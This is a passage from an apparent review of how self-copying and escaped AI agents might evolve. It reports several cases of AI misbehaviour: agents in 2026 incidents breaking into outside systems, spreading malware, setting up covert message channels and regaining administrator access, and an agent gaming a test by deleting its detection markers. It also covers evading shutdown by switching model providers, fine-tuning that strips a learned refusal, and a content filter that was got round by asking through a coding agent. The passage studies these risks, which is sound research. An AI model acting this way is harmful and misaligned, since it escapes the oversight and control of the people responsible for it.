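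After training on 2 billion tokens of the parent's text, the child wrote out 16 genomes, of which 13 worked, and 11 of those 13 were exact copies. The child retained much less of the parent's general ability. Across seven benchmarks, it recovered 36 percent of the parent's margin over chance. On a test where guessing scores 25 percent and the parent scores 65, the child would therefore score about 39. The child answered 28 of 100 factual questions correctly, compared with the parent's 79, and solved easy programming tasks in 39 percent of attempts, compared with 81 percent for the parent.

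More text would probably help, but it is unclear how much. The best-fitting curve levels off at 41 percent of the parent's margin, but a straight line, which implies no ceiling, fits the same measurements just as well. As an illustration, if every generation kept 36 percent of its parent's margin, less than 5 percent of the original would remain after three generations, but nobody has measured such a chain. Hintze trained a single grandchild, on 100 million tokens, and none of its offspring worked. That amount of text had already been too little for a direct child, so the result does not show that teaching must fail in the second generation.

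Training a child on 2 billion tokens takes about two days on a rented high-end processor and costs $100 to $200. Hintze estimates that training 100 children on five times as much text would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. A hundred such cards would cut this to around 16 days per generation, so the expense is a clearer barrier for hobbyists than for a large organization. Escaped agents would have little reason to reproduce this way, though, because copying the weight file is cheaper and loses nothing.

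### Copying the weights and training the copy

The untested mode would combine exact copying with a continuing supply of variation. Each replica would inherit its parent's weights and a body of text, or corpus, and then train further on that corpus, which could change between generations. Hintze proposes this as a way for capable models to keep changing, and calls it Lamarckian self-modification instead of Darwinian evolution. Selection could still act on the inherited changes, however. Hintze knows of no experiment in which a corpus was inherited, mutated and selected, but several have tested parts of the process.

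Further training can erase a model's earlier abilities. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes a model that writes its own fine-tuning data. Its performance on earlier tasks gradually declined as the updates accumulated. A lineage could avoid this by retraining on its whole corpus in every generation, but each copy would then take more compute to produce.

A training corpus deteriorates if it consists only of text written by earlier models. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), models trained for five generations on their own output became much worse at predicting real text. A model with 160 million parameters had 2.13 times the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of a comparison model trained on real data. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.46.

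Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, separates two reasons for such losses. Copying may be inaccurate, or the world may change so that an accurate copy is out of date. Let φ be the chance that fresh data supply a given fact in each generation, σ the chance that copying transmits it, and u the chance that it stops being true. The share of facts that a lineage holds correctly in the long run is then

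q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u))

Suppose fresh data supply 15 percent of the facts each generation. If copying transmits 90 percent of what the parent knows and no facts change, the lineage settles at knowing 64 percent of the facts. It settles at the same level if copying is perfect but a tenth of the facts change each generation, because the share of knowledge copied (σ) and the share of facts that stay the same (1 − u) have the same effect on the result. In the second case, however, the lineage has outdated answers instead of gaps. Without fresh data, the lineage eventually loses all its knowledge unless copying is perfect and no facts change.

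Le also compared lineages that inherited their weights with lineages that did not, using a language model and an invented world of 2,000 facts. Inheriting weights helped when the facts stayed the same but led to more outdated answers when they changed. Escaped agents would likewise inherit methods that no longer worked if defenders kept closing old routes.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran the closest experiment so far to selection on an inherited corpus. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models for ten generations, each time on text from the generation before. With no filtering, a measure of how consistently sentence structure matched meaning rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping only the 70 percent of the text that a larger model rated best on reading and summarizing tasks sustained the measure, but keeping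 a random 70 percent did not.

A corpus can keep its structure over generations if something selects its contents. But in this work an outside judge chose the passages, and no lineage left more descendants because it had better text. Guo and colleagues also restarted from the same original weights every time, so improvements could build up only in the text. An experiment on the untested mode would need many lineages that pass on both weights and text, with each lineage's number of copies depending on how well its models perform.

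### What the design contributed

The coding model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the ancestral genomes and the box, and it ran the experiments under Hintze's direction. Hintze acknowledges that the experiments leave open how a replicator could arise without a designer. This matters less for escaped agents, which people would have designed. Given only a description of the box, five of nine leading models and two of seven open-weight models also wrote working genomes. The provider's content filter blocked the direct request to Opus 5.5, although the same model had written Hintze's genomes as a coding agent.

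The environment is a more serious limit on what the results imply. Hintze capped each population at 100, which made reproductive competition (α) strong from the start. Every model had the same computing budget, so success depended largely on a model's own traits, which raised S. After nearly any error proved fatal to the first ancestor, the 48 lines of arithmetic made the fitness landscape smoother (C). Selection then raised copying fidelity (H) without further help in the population that reproduced through genomes. In an uncontrolled population, differences between host machines could affect success more than differences in copying accuracy.

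The experiments also leave a gap between small models and capable ones. The smallest model that wrote a working genome has 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model that Hintze copied by teaching. Hintze considers tiny replicators the more immediate concern, since they are already cheap enough to evolve. Hintze thinks one could already be bred to exploit a security weakness instead of catching blocks. Such a replicator would lack an AI agent's general abilities and would behave more like a computer worm that mutates.

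## Agent lineages that inherit memory and rewrite themselves

Hintze's replicators were small, except for the larger taught model, which could not pass on most of its knowledge. More capable agents already form lineages, but developers breed them by letting an agent revise the harness around a fixed model, testing the result and building on the versions that do well. Each version inherits the exact weights, but everything else can change. These lineages are therefore the best available evidence on what inherited memory would add to a population of escaped agents that all run the same model.

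### How a change reaches the next agent

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improving agents as systems that turn experience into accumulated gains in ability. A model with fixed weights keeps nothing from one run to the next, so a lesson carries over only if it is saved in the harness or memory file and a later agent loads it.

An agent usually rewrites itself in four steps. The harness logs what the agent did. The agent, or another instance of the same model, looks for failures in the log. It then writes an edit, which may be a rule in the prompt, a fact in memory, a new tool or a change to the harness code. Finally, a new instance starts with the edited files and behaves differently, although its weights are the same.

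Later agents don't inherit every edit. In the harness that *Prime Agent* (2026) describes, an entry belongs to one session unless the agent explicitly asks to make it global. Session entries are like mutations in a skin cell, which offspring don't inherit, and global entries are like mutations in the germ line. An edit that adds one ability may weaken another that the agent gained earlier, as *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) points out. But the *Prime Agent* harness records what prompted each edit and can restore an earlier version, so a lineage can undo a bad change exactly, which organisms can't do.

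### Breeding agents by test score

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a programming agent that edits its own code. It began as one agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, a fixed program picked a parent from an archive of agents. The parent read the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposed one new feature and wrote it into its code to produce a child. If the child could still edit code, it joined the archive.

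An agent's chance of becoming a parent rose with its score and fell with the number of working children it already had. In a simplified version of this rule, an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 50 percent of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 10, while one that solves 20 percent and has none gets 20, so the lower-scoring agent is twice as likely to reproduce next. Natural selection has no such mechanism for giving neglected lineages another chance.

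After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source software, up from 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The useful changes included an editing tool that replaced specific passages instead of whole files, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

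Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without the archive, in which each agent modified only the latest working version of itself. This version did worse because one poor edit held back every later one. In the full version, the line leading to the best agent twice passed through a child that scored lower than its parent. Although agents made every change on purpose, keeping many variants and choosing among them still improved the results.

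*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Population-Centered Evolution, that changes what a parent knows when it produces a child. In each generation, a rule that weighs performance and novelty selects two parents, and each produces one child. Before a parent produces its child, a separate agent compares how every earlier agent in the population handled a particular task. It reports how often each outcome occurred, suggests a pattern that might explain the differences and names files worth inspecting. The child inherits its code from one parent but can benefit from lessons from the whole population.

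In ten generations, Population-Centered Evolution raised scores from 52.0 to 72.1 percent on SWE-bench and from 65.1 to 96.7 percent on Polyglot. Yan and colleagues compared it with Group-Evolving Agents, an earlier method in which only the selected parents share their records. With the same models, starting harness and rule for choosing parents, the earlier method reached 68.9 percent on SWE-bench and 90.8 percent on Polyglot. In a longer Polyglot run, Population-Centered Evolution had produced an agent by the third generation that solved all 60 tasks used for selection. The earlier method's best agent appeared in the fourteenth generation and solved 91.7 percent of them.

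Informed edits still produced many poor offspring. In the main Polyglot run, one fifth-generation agent solved all 60 tasks, but the ten children born after it solved between 34 and 59. Some of that spread is chance, since the fifth-generation agent solved between 56 and 60 tasks when Yan and colleagues tested it five more times, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a score of 34.

### What a new run takes from an old one

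An agent can also start with its predecessor's files. In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models play Pokémon, a series of long role-playing games. At regular intervals, a second instance of the same model read the recent log and rewrote the prompt, memory, skills (reusable routines) and sub-agents (specialized helpers). The researchers started some later runs with the skills, sub-agents and memory of one successful earlier run, but there was no population and no rule for choosing parents.

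The benefit of self-editing depended on the model. On Pokémon Emerald, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, reached every milestone for a median of $130 in fees when it built its own harness from scratch. With a bare harness, it reached 98 percent of them for $215. The much weaker Flash-Lite reached 20 percent with the bare harness and at most 13 percent with any self-edited one. A small model on a household device might gain nothing from notes that help a larger one, even if it received them intact.

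Karten and colleagues also counted how often the later runs used what they had inherited. On Emerald, at least 98 percent of the skills, sub-agents and memories that agents called on came from the earlier run. On Pokémon Red, agents that could keep editing their harness kept using inherited skills and memories, but only 6 percent of their sub-agent calls went to inherited sub-agents. They mostly called new ones they had written, which had been through less repair, and according to the paper's appendix their progress fell below that of the bare harness. According to the main text, however, these same runs were more efficient than runs from scratch at every milestone, so the results for Red are hard to interpret.

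The files arrived complete in all these runs, so an agent can inherit a helper perfectly and still not use it, much as a cell can carry a gene it never switches on. Most of the memory entries that agents wrote were never used. For a rogue AI population, the fidelity that matters to selection is how closely a replica's behaviour matches its parent's, and comparing their files would overestimate it.

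### When the weights change too

In all these systems the model was fixed, but an agent with access to its own weights might change them. In September, the security company Irregular (2026) reported such a case in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. One open-weight model powered both a coding agent and an application that translated plain-language requests into an invented query language. The application got none of its test queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving wrong answers and asked it to fix this, without mentioning training. The agent identified the shared model as the cause, fine-tuned it and installed the new version, which then powered both the application and future instances of the agent.

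The agent had access to the model's weights, training tools and a way to deploy a new version. Access to the weights and training tools made agents more likely to propose fine-tuning, while an obvious fix in the application's code made them less likely to do so. Capable models often thought of fine-tuning unprompted but completed the whole update less reliably. Irregular also showed that such an update could remove a refusal the model had learned, and could store sensitive information that the model later reproduced without access to the source.

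In this case the harness persisted but the weights did not, so an agent's next instance would run the same instructions on a different model. In experiments that moved harnesses between models, the best harness from the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 50 percent of SWE-bench tasks with the model it evolved on, 33 percent with another model and 59.5 percent with a third. Yan and colleagues tried the harness from Population-Centered Evolution with seven other models, and it outperformed the starting harness with all of them, by 25.7 percentage points on average. Useful changes to a harness can therefore outlast a change of model, though the benefit varies. Restraints that exist only in the weights may not, as the lost refusal shows.

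Researchers don't agree on which part of an AI agent counts as the agent. Gorbachev, in *Compound Agents Agenda*, a November 2026 post, notes that most of an agent's capabilities lie in its weights, but doubts that an agent would try to preserve them. Selection depends on which parts pass to offspring together. In Irregular's setup, one update changed every instance at once, so it created no difference between them. If escaped agents each kept their own copy of the weights, an update to one copy would start a separate lineage, and exact copying would preserve the change. This would be one round of the untested copy-and-fine-tune mode from Hintze's list, and repeated rounds would supply variation that agents with identical weights lack.

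People have already produced many such lines. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share and adapt models. They compared models using metadata and model cards, the descriptions that accompany uploads. Models in the same family resembled each other more than they resembled models outside it, as inheritance requires. But siblings tended to resemble each other more than they resembled their parent.

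Random copying errors would give the opposite pattern, with siblings less alike than parent and child. Suppose a model has 100 traits and each child changes ten at random. A child differs from its parent in ten traits and from its sibling in about 18. If the siblings share eight of their ten changes, they differ from each other in only four traits. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation in these families is fast and directed. Licences, for example, shifted from restrictive commercial terms toward more permissive ones, often in violation of the parent model's licence. Models in these lineages inherit traits, but many of a child's traits depend on what developers currently want.

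### How fast directed adaptation could be

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways in which a population can adjust when its environment changes. An example with escaped agents shows how their model works. Suppose agents can copy themselves by route A or route B, and in each generation defenders happen to block one route for everybody. Agents that chose the open route all leave the same number of replicas, and the others leave none. A lineage that always uses one route eventually dies out. It grows fastest in the long run if the fraction using route A, f, equals the probability p that A is open. Any other fraction costs it an average amount of growth per generation of

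R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Now suppose p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. Most agents still use route A 40 percent of the time, but one in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already uses it 60 percent of the time. Under what Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behaviour, and the better one slowly replaces the other. Under Lamarckian evolution, the 40 percent lineage also learns, closing a fixed share λ of its remaining gap to 60 percent each generation and passing the improvement on. Under agent-directed evolution, it first generates n variants of its behaviour, keeps the one an evaluator rates best, and then learns as before.

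The table shows the average number of generations each takes to cut the lost growth to a given share of its starting value. Learning closes 10 percent of the gap per generation, and the agent tries one variant, which closes up to half of the gap.

| Remaining loss | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 |

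The main result is that this ranking holds in the long run whenever learning closes more than about 8 percent of the gap per generation. Each added variant helps, but by less than the one before. With ten variants instead of one, the agent-directed population reaches the 1 percent mark in 3.9 generations instead of 6.2.

The Darwinian population adapts slowly mainly because its better lineage starts out rare, at one in 10,000. That lineage gains about 8 percent on the other each generation, so it needs about 114 generations to become as common. If it started at one in ten, it would need about 27, so the difference in the table depends heavily on the starting share. The model also leaves out mutation, so the Darwinian population could never adapt without that lineage. A real population with a steady supply of mutations might do better.

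Learning also weakens selection in this model. As the mismatched lineage improves, the better-matched lineage loses its advantage, and in the long run the speed of adaptation depends only on how fast agents learn. If agents closed only 5 percent of the gap each generation, the population would eventually adapt more slowly than under selection alone, but it would still reach the 1 percent mark in about 45 generations, well before the Darwinian population.

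### Whether inherited memory makes agents more Darwinian

This evidence may mean that inherited memory gives a population of agents with identical weights the heritable variation it otherwise lacks. Each edit to a prompt, tool or note can create a difference that replicas inherit, and the breeding experiments show that such differences can greatly affect performance. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that inheriting acquired improvements would speed up evolution.

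Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that the evolution of AI is likely to be less paradigmatically Darwinian than that of living things, for three reasons. If agents share improvements across lineages, their lines of descent mix and selection weakens. Changes may come as large designed leaps instead of small steps. And intelligent agents, human or artificial, direct both variation and selection, though Boudry and Friederich consider their control over selection more important. They accept that agents copying themselves without human supervision could start to evolve by blind natural selection, but they think it possible, perhaps even plausible, that intelligent agents would plan their own evolution instead.

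Each side is right about different parameters, and on some of them both are partly right.

| Parameter | Inherited memory and code | Directed change and sharing |
|---|---|---|
| V, abundance of variation | Raises it, because agents with the same weights can now differ in lasting ways. | Lowers it if agents all adopt the same improvements. |
| H, fidelity of heredity | Raises it for lessons that each agent would otherwise have to learn again. | Lowers it, because a child may resemble unrelated agents as much as its parent. |
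| C, continuity of the fitness landscape | Raises it, because small edits can bring small gains. | Makes it matter less, because one large edit can skip the poor versions in between. |
| S, dependence of success on intrinsic traits | Raises it, because a better harness can bring more replicas on the same host. | Has little direct effect, though sharing evens out differences between agents. |

Yan and colleagues measured something close to horizontal transmission by looking at tasks that neither of a child's selected parents had solved but some other agent had. On Polyglot, children in Population-Centered Evolution solved 73 percent of these tasks, compared with 45 percent under the earlier method. Some children would have solved them without sharing, so the difference is a better guide to the effect of sharing than either figure alone. On SWE-bench, the figures were 36 and 33 percent, a difference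 that means little because the two runs of each method differed by more than ten points.

Lineages persisted even though lessons also passed horizontally, because each child still took its code from one parent. In the longest run, a single early agent was a parent of 30 of the 36 children born after it. Descent would become tangled if agents copied working code from many sources, which escaped agents could easily do when the parts of that code don't depend on one another.

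Directed change is harder to place, because Godfrey-Smith's list has no parameter for it. A population could in principle score high on all eight parameters while its agents chose every edit deliberately, but selection would then explain less of the improvement. In three Polyglot runs of Population-Centered Evolution, the largest single-step gains were 17 to 19 tasks out of 60, and in each case the parent had solved fewer tasks than the median agent. Those gains came from the edits, not from selection, because choosing such a parent would by itself have lowered the score.

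A process can therefore become less Darwinian and adapt faster. Lo and Zhao's ranking is a theoretical example. In the experimental comparison of Yan and colleagues' method with the earlier one, wider sharing and larger leaps produced better agents in fewer generations.

Both examples rely on a trustworthy test, and testing takes a lot of compute. A full Polyglot run of Population-Centered Evolution used 0.41 billion tokens to produce and test 20 children, or about 20 million each. At the 34,000 tokens a day that Zhou and Freeman's television boxes generated, one agent would need about 600 days per child, though the time could be shorter because models usually read faster than they write. Agents on weak hardware might have to make edits with little testing, and selection would then determine which edits persist.

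A test can also reward the wrong behaviour. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent got a perfect score on a test for invented tool results by removing the markers the test used to detect them. Lo and Zhao show that with a mistaken evaluator, searching harder only takes agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. If the evaluator in the earlier example favoured using route A half the time when 60 percent was best, the learning lineage would settle at half. A lineage that used route A 60 percent of the time would then grow only about 2 percent faster per generation, and starting from one in 10,000 it would take roughly 450 generations to become as common. Selection would still correct the error eventually, because it acts on how many replicas agents leave.

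Agents can mislead themselves without any outside evaluator. In an earlier Pokémon run that Karten and colleagues describe, an agent wrote a menu tool, deleted the old one and added a note telling itself to trust the new tool's output. It called the tool incorrectly and repeated the failed call 842 times. A replica that inherited the note would also have inherited the misplaced trust in the tool's output.

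Escaped agents would have particular trouble learning what gets them removed. A deleted agent leaves no note about what gave it away, so later generations inherit notes only from survivors, who may not know why they survived. Learning and deliberate edits could quickly improve skills whose results an agent can see, such as getting a model to run on a new device. Selection would matter more for traits that affect detection, because defenders would remove the lineages that attracted attention. The same population's evolution might therefore be fairly Darwinian for traits that affect detection and hardly Darwinian for skills with visible results.

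## Self-spreading software and AI personas observed in the wild

Defenders have been removing self-copying programs from other people's computers for about four decades. If copying and removal were enough to make software evolve, we should see it in computer viruses by now. Chatbot-written text has also begun to spread between users, and in 2026 AI agents broke into outside systems several times. In each case, it matters what made the copies and whether the copies inherited anything that affected their success.

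### Viruses and worms

A computer virus attaches itself to other files and spreads when people run or share them, while a worm spreads across a network on its own. Researchers built experimental worms early on, but the famous one is the worm that Robert Tappan Morris released in 1988. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* describes it as an internet-wide disaster. The Morris worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it copied itself anyway, and the extra copies slowed machines to a standstill. A less disruptive version might have lasted longer, but every copy was the same program, so selection had no such variant to favour.

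Most computer viruses and worms copy themselves with almost no variation, so they resemble a population of agents with identical weights. When the owner of a machine fixes the weakness that a worm exploits, every copy loses access to that machine, and there is no variant that can get around the fix.

Antivirus programs recognize known sequences of code, so from about 1990 some virus writers added routines that scramble each copy. The scrambled copy looks different but does the same things, much as some changes to a gene leave its protein unchanged. The disguise affects survival, since a scanner may catch one copy and miss another. But every copy passes on the same scrambling routine, which gives its offspring new disguises, so the offspring of a surviving copy are no safer than those of any other.

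New functions in malicious software come from people. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have drawn family trees of these programs by comparing their code, as biologists compare DNA. The trees show real lines of descent, but programmers created nearly every branch, and many programs have several parents because their writers borrowed from more than one source. After the author of Mirai, a program that hijacks cameras and routers, published its source code in 2016, other people soon produced many variants. The variants differ in heritable ways, and some spread much better than others, but no copy of Mirai produced a new variant by itself.

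A few viruses did change without anyone rewriting them. In the 1990s, bugs in Microsoft Word sometimes damaged viruses written in its macro language while copying them. Some damaged copies could still spread, and antivirus researchers listed them as new variants. These were inherited mutations, but most broke a feature or had no effect. There seems to be no well-documented case of one making a virus better at spreading. This is unsurprising, because a random change to a program usually breaks it, as it did in Hintze's first self-replicating model.

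The philosopher Maarten Boudry sees this record as a natural experiment. When a reader asked how feral software could become when every processor has an owner, he replied that viruses and worms have had billions of machines to attack since the 1980s and still haven't taken over the internet. An escaped AI would likewise face an industry devoted to finding it, in an arms race that neither side wins decisively.

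The record is good evidence about defence but much weaker evidence about evolution. Human authors supplied nearly all of the viruses' useful mutations, although Boudry describes the viruses as "constantly mutating". The record therefore shows what happens when programs copy themselves for forty years but generate little useful variation themselves. An agent that can rewrite its own instructions might generate more, though it would face the same defenders.

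### Malware that uses language models

Some malicious programs already use a language model to rewrite themselves. One that Google described, PROMPTFLUX, uses the company's Gemini model to rewrite its source code every hour to avoid detection, and saves each new version (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Many of the AI-based programs Google found were still experimental, according to the same article.

This could differ from ordinary scrambling because, if each rewrite starts from the last saved version, changes accumulate, including mistakes, and a copy could pass them on. If 2 percent of rewrites broke the program, only about 3 percent of copies would still work after a week of hourly rewriting. The rewriting is meant to change how the program looks, which helps only until antivirus companies learn to recognize the new look. There is no evidence in either account that PROMPTFLUX has acquired a new ability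 this way.

A worm with a language model could also cope with new conditions without inheriting changes. Researchers writing on the blog CleverHans tested one in an isolated network of varied devices. Defenders can stop an ordinary worm by fixing the weakness it exploits, but this one looked for a different weakness on each machine. If every copy can find a new route when an old one closes, copies that already have the new route gain little from it, and selection among copies is weaker.

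Self-rewriting agents therefore weaken Boudry's comparison, but mainly as a guide to how hard they would be to contain. The malware record contains no clear case of a program that improved its own function and passed the improvement to its copies. But almost none of the programs in it were capable of this, so the record can't show that agents wouldn't do it.

### Agents defined by text files

The March 2026 post *personality self replicators* argues that agents such as OpenClaw could combine the strengths of viruses and AI models. Viruses copy themselves easily but can't plan, while capable models can plan, but their weights are hard to steal and move. An agent defined by a few text files can plan and also copy itself easily, as long as it can reach some model to run on.

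In the post's example, an owner asks an OpenClaw agent to make a copy of itself. The agent rents a server with the owner's account, installs the free OpenClaw software, copies over its personality files and starts the new instance. This becomes a problem if the owner stops paying attention, or if the agent runs on a service that nobody can easily shut down and finds its own money to rent the server.

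Evolution would then need little more. An agent mutates whenever it adds a line to its personality file or history, and its copies inherit that line. Agents that spread better leave more copies, so over time the population would become better at surviving and spreading, within the limits of the models it uses. The post also notes that such agents could change a lot and still function. That would give them a much smoother fitness landscape than computer viruses have, because a language model can usually interpret a clumsy sentence, while a processor can't run a damaged instruction.

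All of this is a forecast. The post reports no agent that has spread this way, and it describes Moltbunker, a project advertising hosting beyond human control, as probably a cryptocurrency scam. At least one developer has set out to build self-replicating agents and release them. Much of what an agent writes in its files would concern its current tasks and not affect how many copies it leaves, so a high rate of change doesn't guarantee much useful variation.

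Attempts to shut such agents down could change that quickly. The post lists several places where people could intervene, including server companies, model providers and payment services. Suppose 1,000 agents use one model provider, and 50 have inherited a note on how to switch to another. If the provider blocks them all, 950 agents stop and every survivor has the note, so its share rises from 5 percent to 100 percent. Antibiotics make resistant bacteria common in the same way. This selection would not happen if every agent could work out how to switch when it needed to, or if no useful alternative remained.

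Lines of descent would be less clear than in bacteria. According to the post, such agents could "promiscuously split and combine", without sharp boundaries between species. An agent might take its goals from one file and its methods from another, or read a stranger's notes and keep the best parts. Free sharing like this would make it hard for selection to preserve useful combinations.

### Persona text that users carry

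Text that shapes chatbot personas has also spread between people. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) is based on hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. A shorter article on the same research, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, describes people who post on behalf of chatbots that claim to be sentient and have a quasi-religious interest in recursion and "The Spiral". Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas. Users shared "seeds", which prompt another chatbot to take on a similar character, and "spores", which preserve a persona so someone can revive it later.

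*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, applies the biology of parasites to these reports. It argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information and that the persona is more like a symptom. A pattern could therefore spread well and harm users even if the persona it produces sincerely expresses kind intentions. How a pattern spreads should affect how much harm it does. A pattern that depends on a long relationship with a user spreads better if the user stays well, but one that spreads through text in a future model's training data needs the user only until the text is online.

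Lopez documented the posts, the spread of personas between models, and a concentration of cases in OpenAI's GPT-4o after it gained a memory feature. Some users also posted coded exchanges between chatbots. It is still conjecture that the personas form separate lines of descent, or that selection has made some of them better at spreading.

The main difficulty is telling whether a persona was copied or arose independently. Models that learned from much the same text might produce similar mystical characters for many users who never saw a seed. A reader of *Persona Parasitology* suggested this, arguing that vaguely spiritual text is common in training data and appeals strongly to some users, so a model trained to keep people engaged would tend to drift toward it. The essay itself compares the patterns to prions, since they can arise spontaneously and then spread by reshaping what is already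 there. Godfrey-Smith's doubts about whether prions really reproduce would then apply here too, since a seed may do little more than bring out a character the model could already produce.

In laboratory experiments without users, described in *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues had models exchange messages only with one another. They found that prompts tended to emerge that made any receiving model reply with something similar. The Spiral Personas are a less clear case of text copying itself, since users chose most of what to paste and where to post it.

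*Persona Parasitology* predicts that if selection is strong, different strains will specialize in different routes of spread, such as private relationships or public posting. Features that help a pattern spread, such as a wish to continue existing, should persist, while decorative ones such as spirals should drift. If the personas still look much alike in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. Researchers could now run this test on archived posts. However, a persona that took one to four weeks to reach each new user would have had only about 16 to 65 generations since the first reports in September 2025, and the loss of old models would have interrupted some of those lines.

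The table compares ordinary malware with the two kinds of text replicator. The scores for text-file agents are inferred from the proposal, since nobody has observed such a population.

| Replicator | Fidelity | Variation | Descent | What people have observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses and worms | High. Copies are exact apart from disguises, which are not inherited. | Very low within one program. Authors write new versions. | Clear for copies of one program, tangled where authors borrow code. | Spread over about four decades, with no clear case of useful change without an author |
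| Text-file agents | High for the files, lower for behaviour, which also depends on the model. | High, though many changes would not matter to spreading. | Potentially tangled, because files can split and merge. | No self-sustained spread |
| Persona text | High for a pasted seed, low to intermediate for the persona it produces. | High, because each conversation adds to the persona. | Mostly unknown, because similar personas can arise separately. | Spread by users, with no measurement of selection |

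### The 2026 incidents

AI agents reached outside systems without permission several times in 2026. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents, involving seven runs by Claude models. In each run, a single instance worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it. The package did not include the model's weights, instructions or memory, so this was closer to a person releasing a virus than to an agent reproducing.

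In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents running on Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. The agents were again trying to spread a program rather than themselves.

In the largest incident, in July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill that was meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had started the agents, and they stopped when their budgets ran out or when something external ended their runs. The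 agents ran a control program on some of Hugging Face's servers, but it followed commands from agents running elsewhere and couldn't act as an agent itself.

The agents therefore varied and cooperated but did not reproduce, so they did not meet Lewontin's conditions for a Darwinian population. About 95 percent ran on the same internal OpenAI model. Some gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the others. Selection normally acts against such sacrifices among competing individuals, but it could not here because the agents had no descendants. Cells in a body make similar sacrifices, and because they have nearly the same genes, a sacrifice that helps the body helps copies of those genes.

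Information did pass from one agent to the next. The agent that set up the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent appeared with the same task and a larger budget, and the first agent gave it a file of findings so that it could take over. The new agent then organized hundreds of others. The file resembles the inherited notes in Zhou and Freeman's experiment, except that the agents arranged the handover themselves.

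METR could also trace how some conventions spread. On July 9 one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, created its own and told others how to use it, and it attracted a few messages. Later a third agent made one. Seven minutes after that, a fourth agent looked at the third's mailbox, decided a mailbox would be easier to search than the whole board, and copied the idea. This is the earliest clear case of copying that METR found. The fourth agent's mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

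Agents began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. By the end of July 13, at least 19 agents had published keys and posted 429 signed messages. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and also began signing messages, though METR did not study that group.

The conventions come closer to a Darwinian population than the agents do. They varied, agents copied them, and some spread while others disappeared. METR could also trace their descent unusually well, because it could match nearly every message to the agent that wrote it and sometimes tell copying from independent invention. But agents deliberately chose conventions that looked useful to them, and the record covers less than a week. Nobody has shown that repeated small changes built up a convention that no single agent could have designed.

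The agents also kept their habit of leaving each other messages after all their earlier messages were erased. They had used the same kind of server for this since May. OpenAI replaced the server on July 6, which erased the messages, and a new board appeared two days later. OpenAI explained that the internal model had been in training while the earlier boards existed, and that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels in rare cases. Serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, became much more frequent in one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

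The tendency to communicate had therefore become part of the weights, and every new agent received an exact copy of them. Unlike a mailbox convention, it could reach the next generation without a surviving message. But OpenAI's training produced the change, and OpenAI's staff started the agents that carried it. A rogue population would have to do both itself, or at least keep and copy its own changed weights.

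The agents' files also helped agents running on a different internal model, which found them on the server on July 19 and used them to regain the administrator access that earlier agents had obtained. No agent had to stay running in the meantime. Similarly, a beaver can move into an abandoned dam built by beavers it isn't related to. This kind of advantage lasts as long as the files do, but any agent that finds the files can use them, so it doesn't particularly benefit descendants of the agents that left them.

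OpenAI's response ended both kinds of inheritance. It disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, locked away the model's weights, and by July 25 had stopped training and running the model and its derivatives. It could do this because it controlled the only known copies of the weights. If the agents had run on an open-weight model, OpenAI could have stopped its own agents and deleted their messages, but anyone else with the weights could have started more.

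## The dispute over whether escaped AI would evolve like a wild population

Researchers disagree about how Darwinian AI development is while developers have the kind of control that let OpenAI end the July incident. They also disagree about what would happen if developers lost that control. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks opened the debate in 2023, and in 2026 researchers took it up in letters in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

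### Hendrycks's argument

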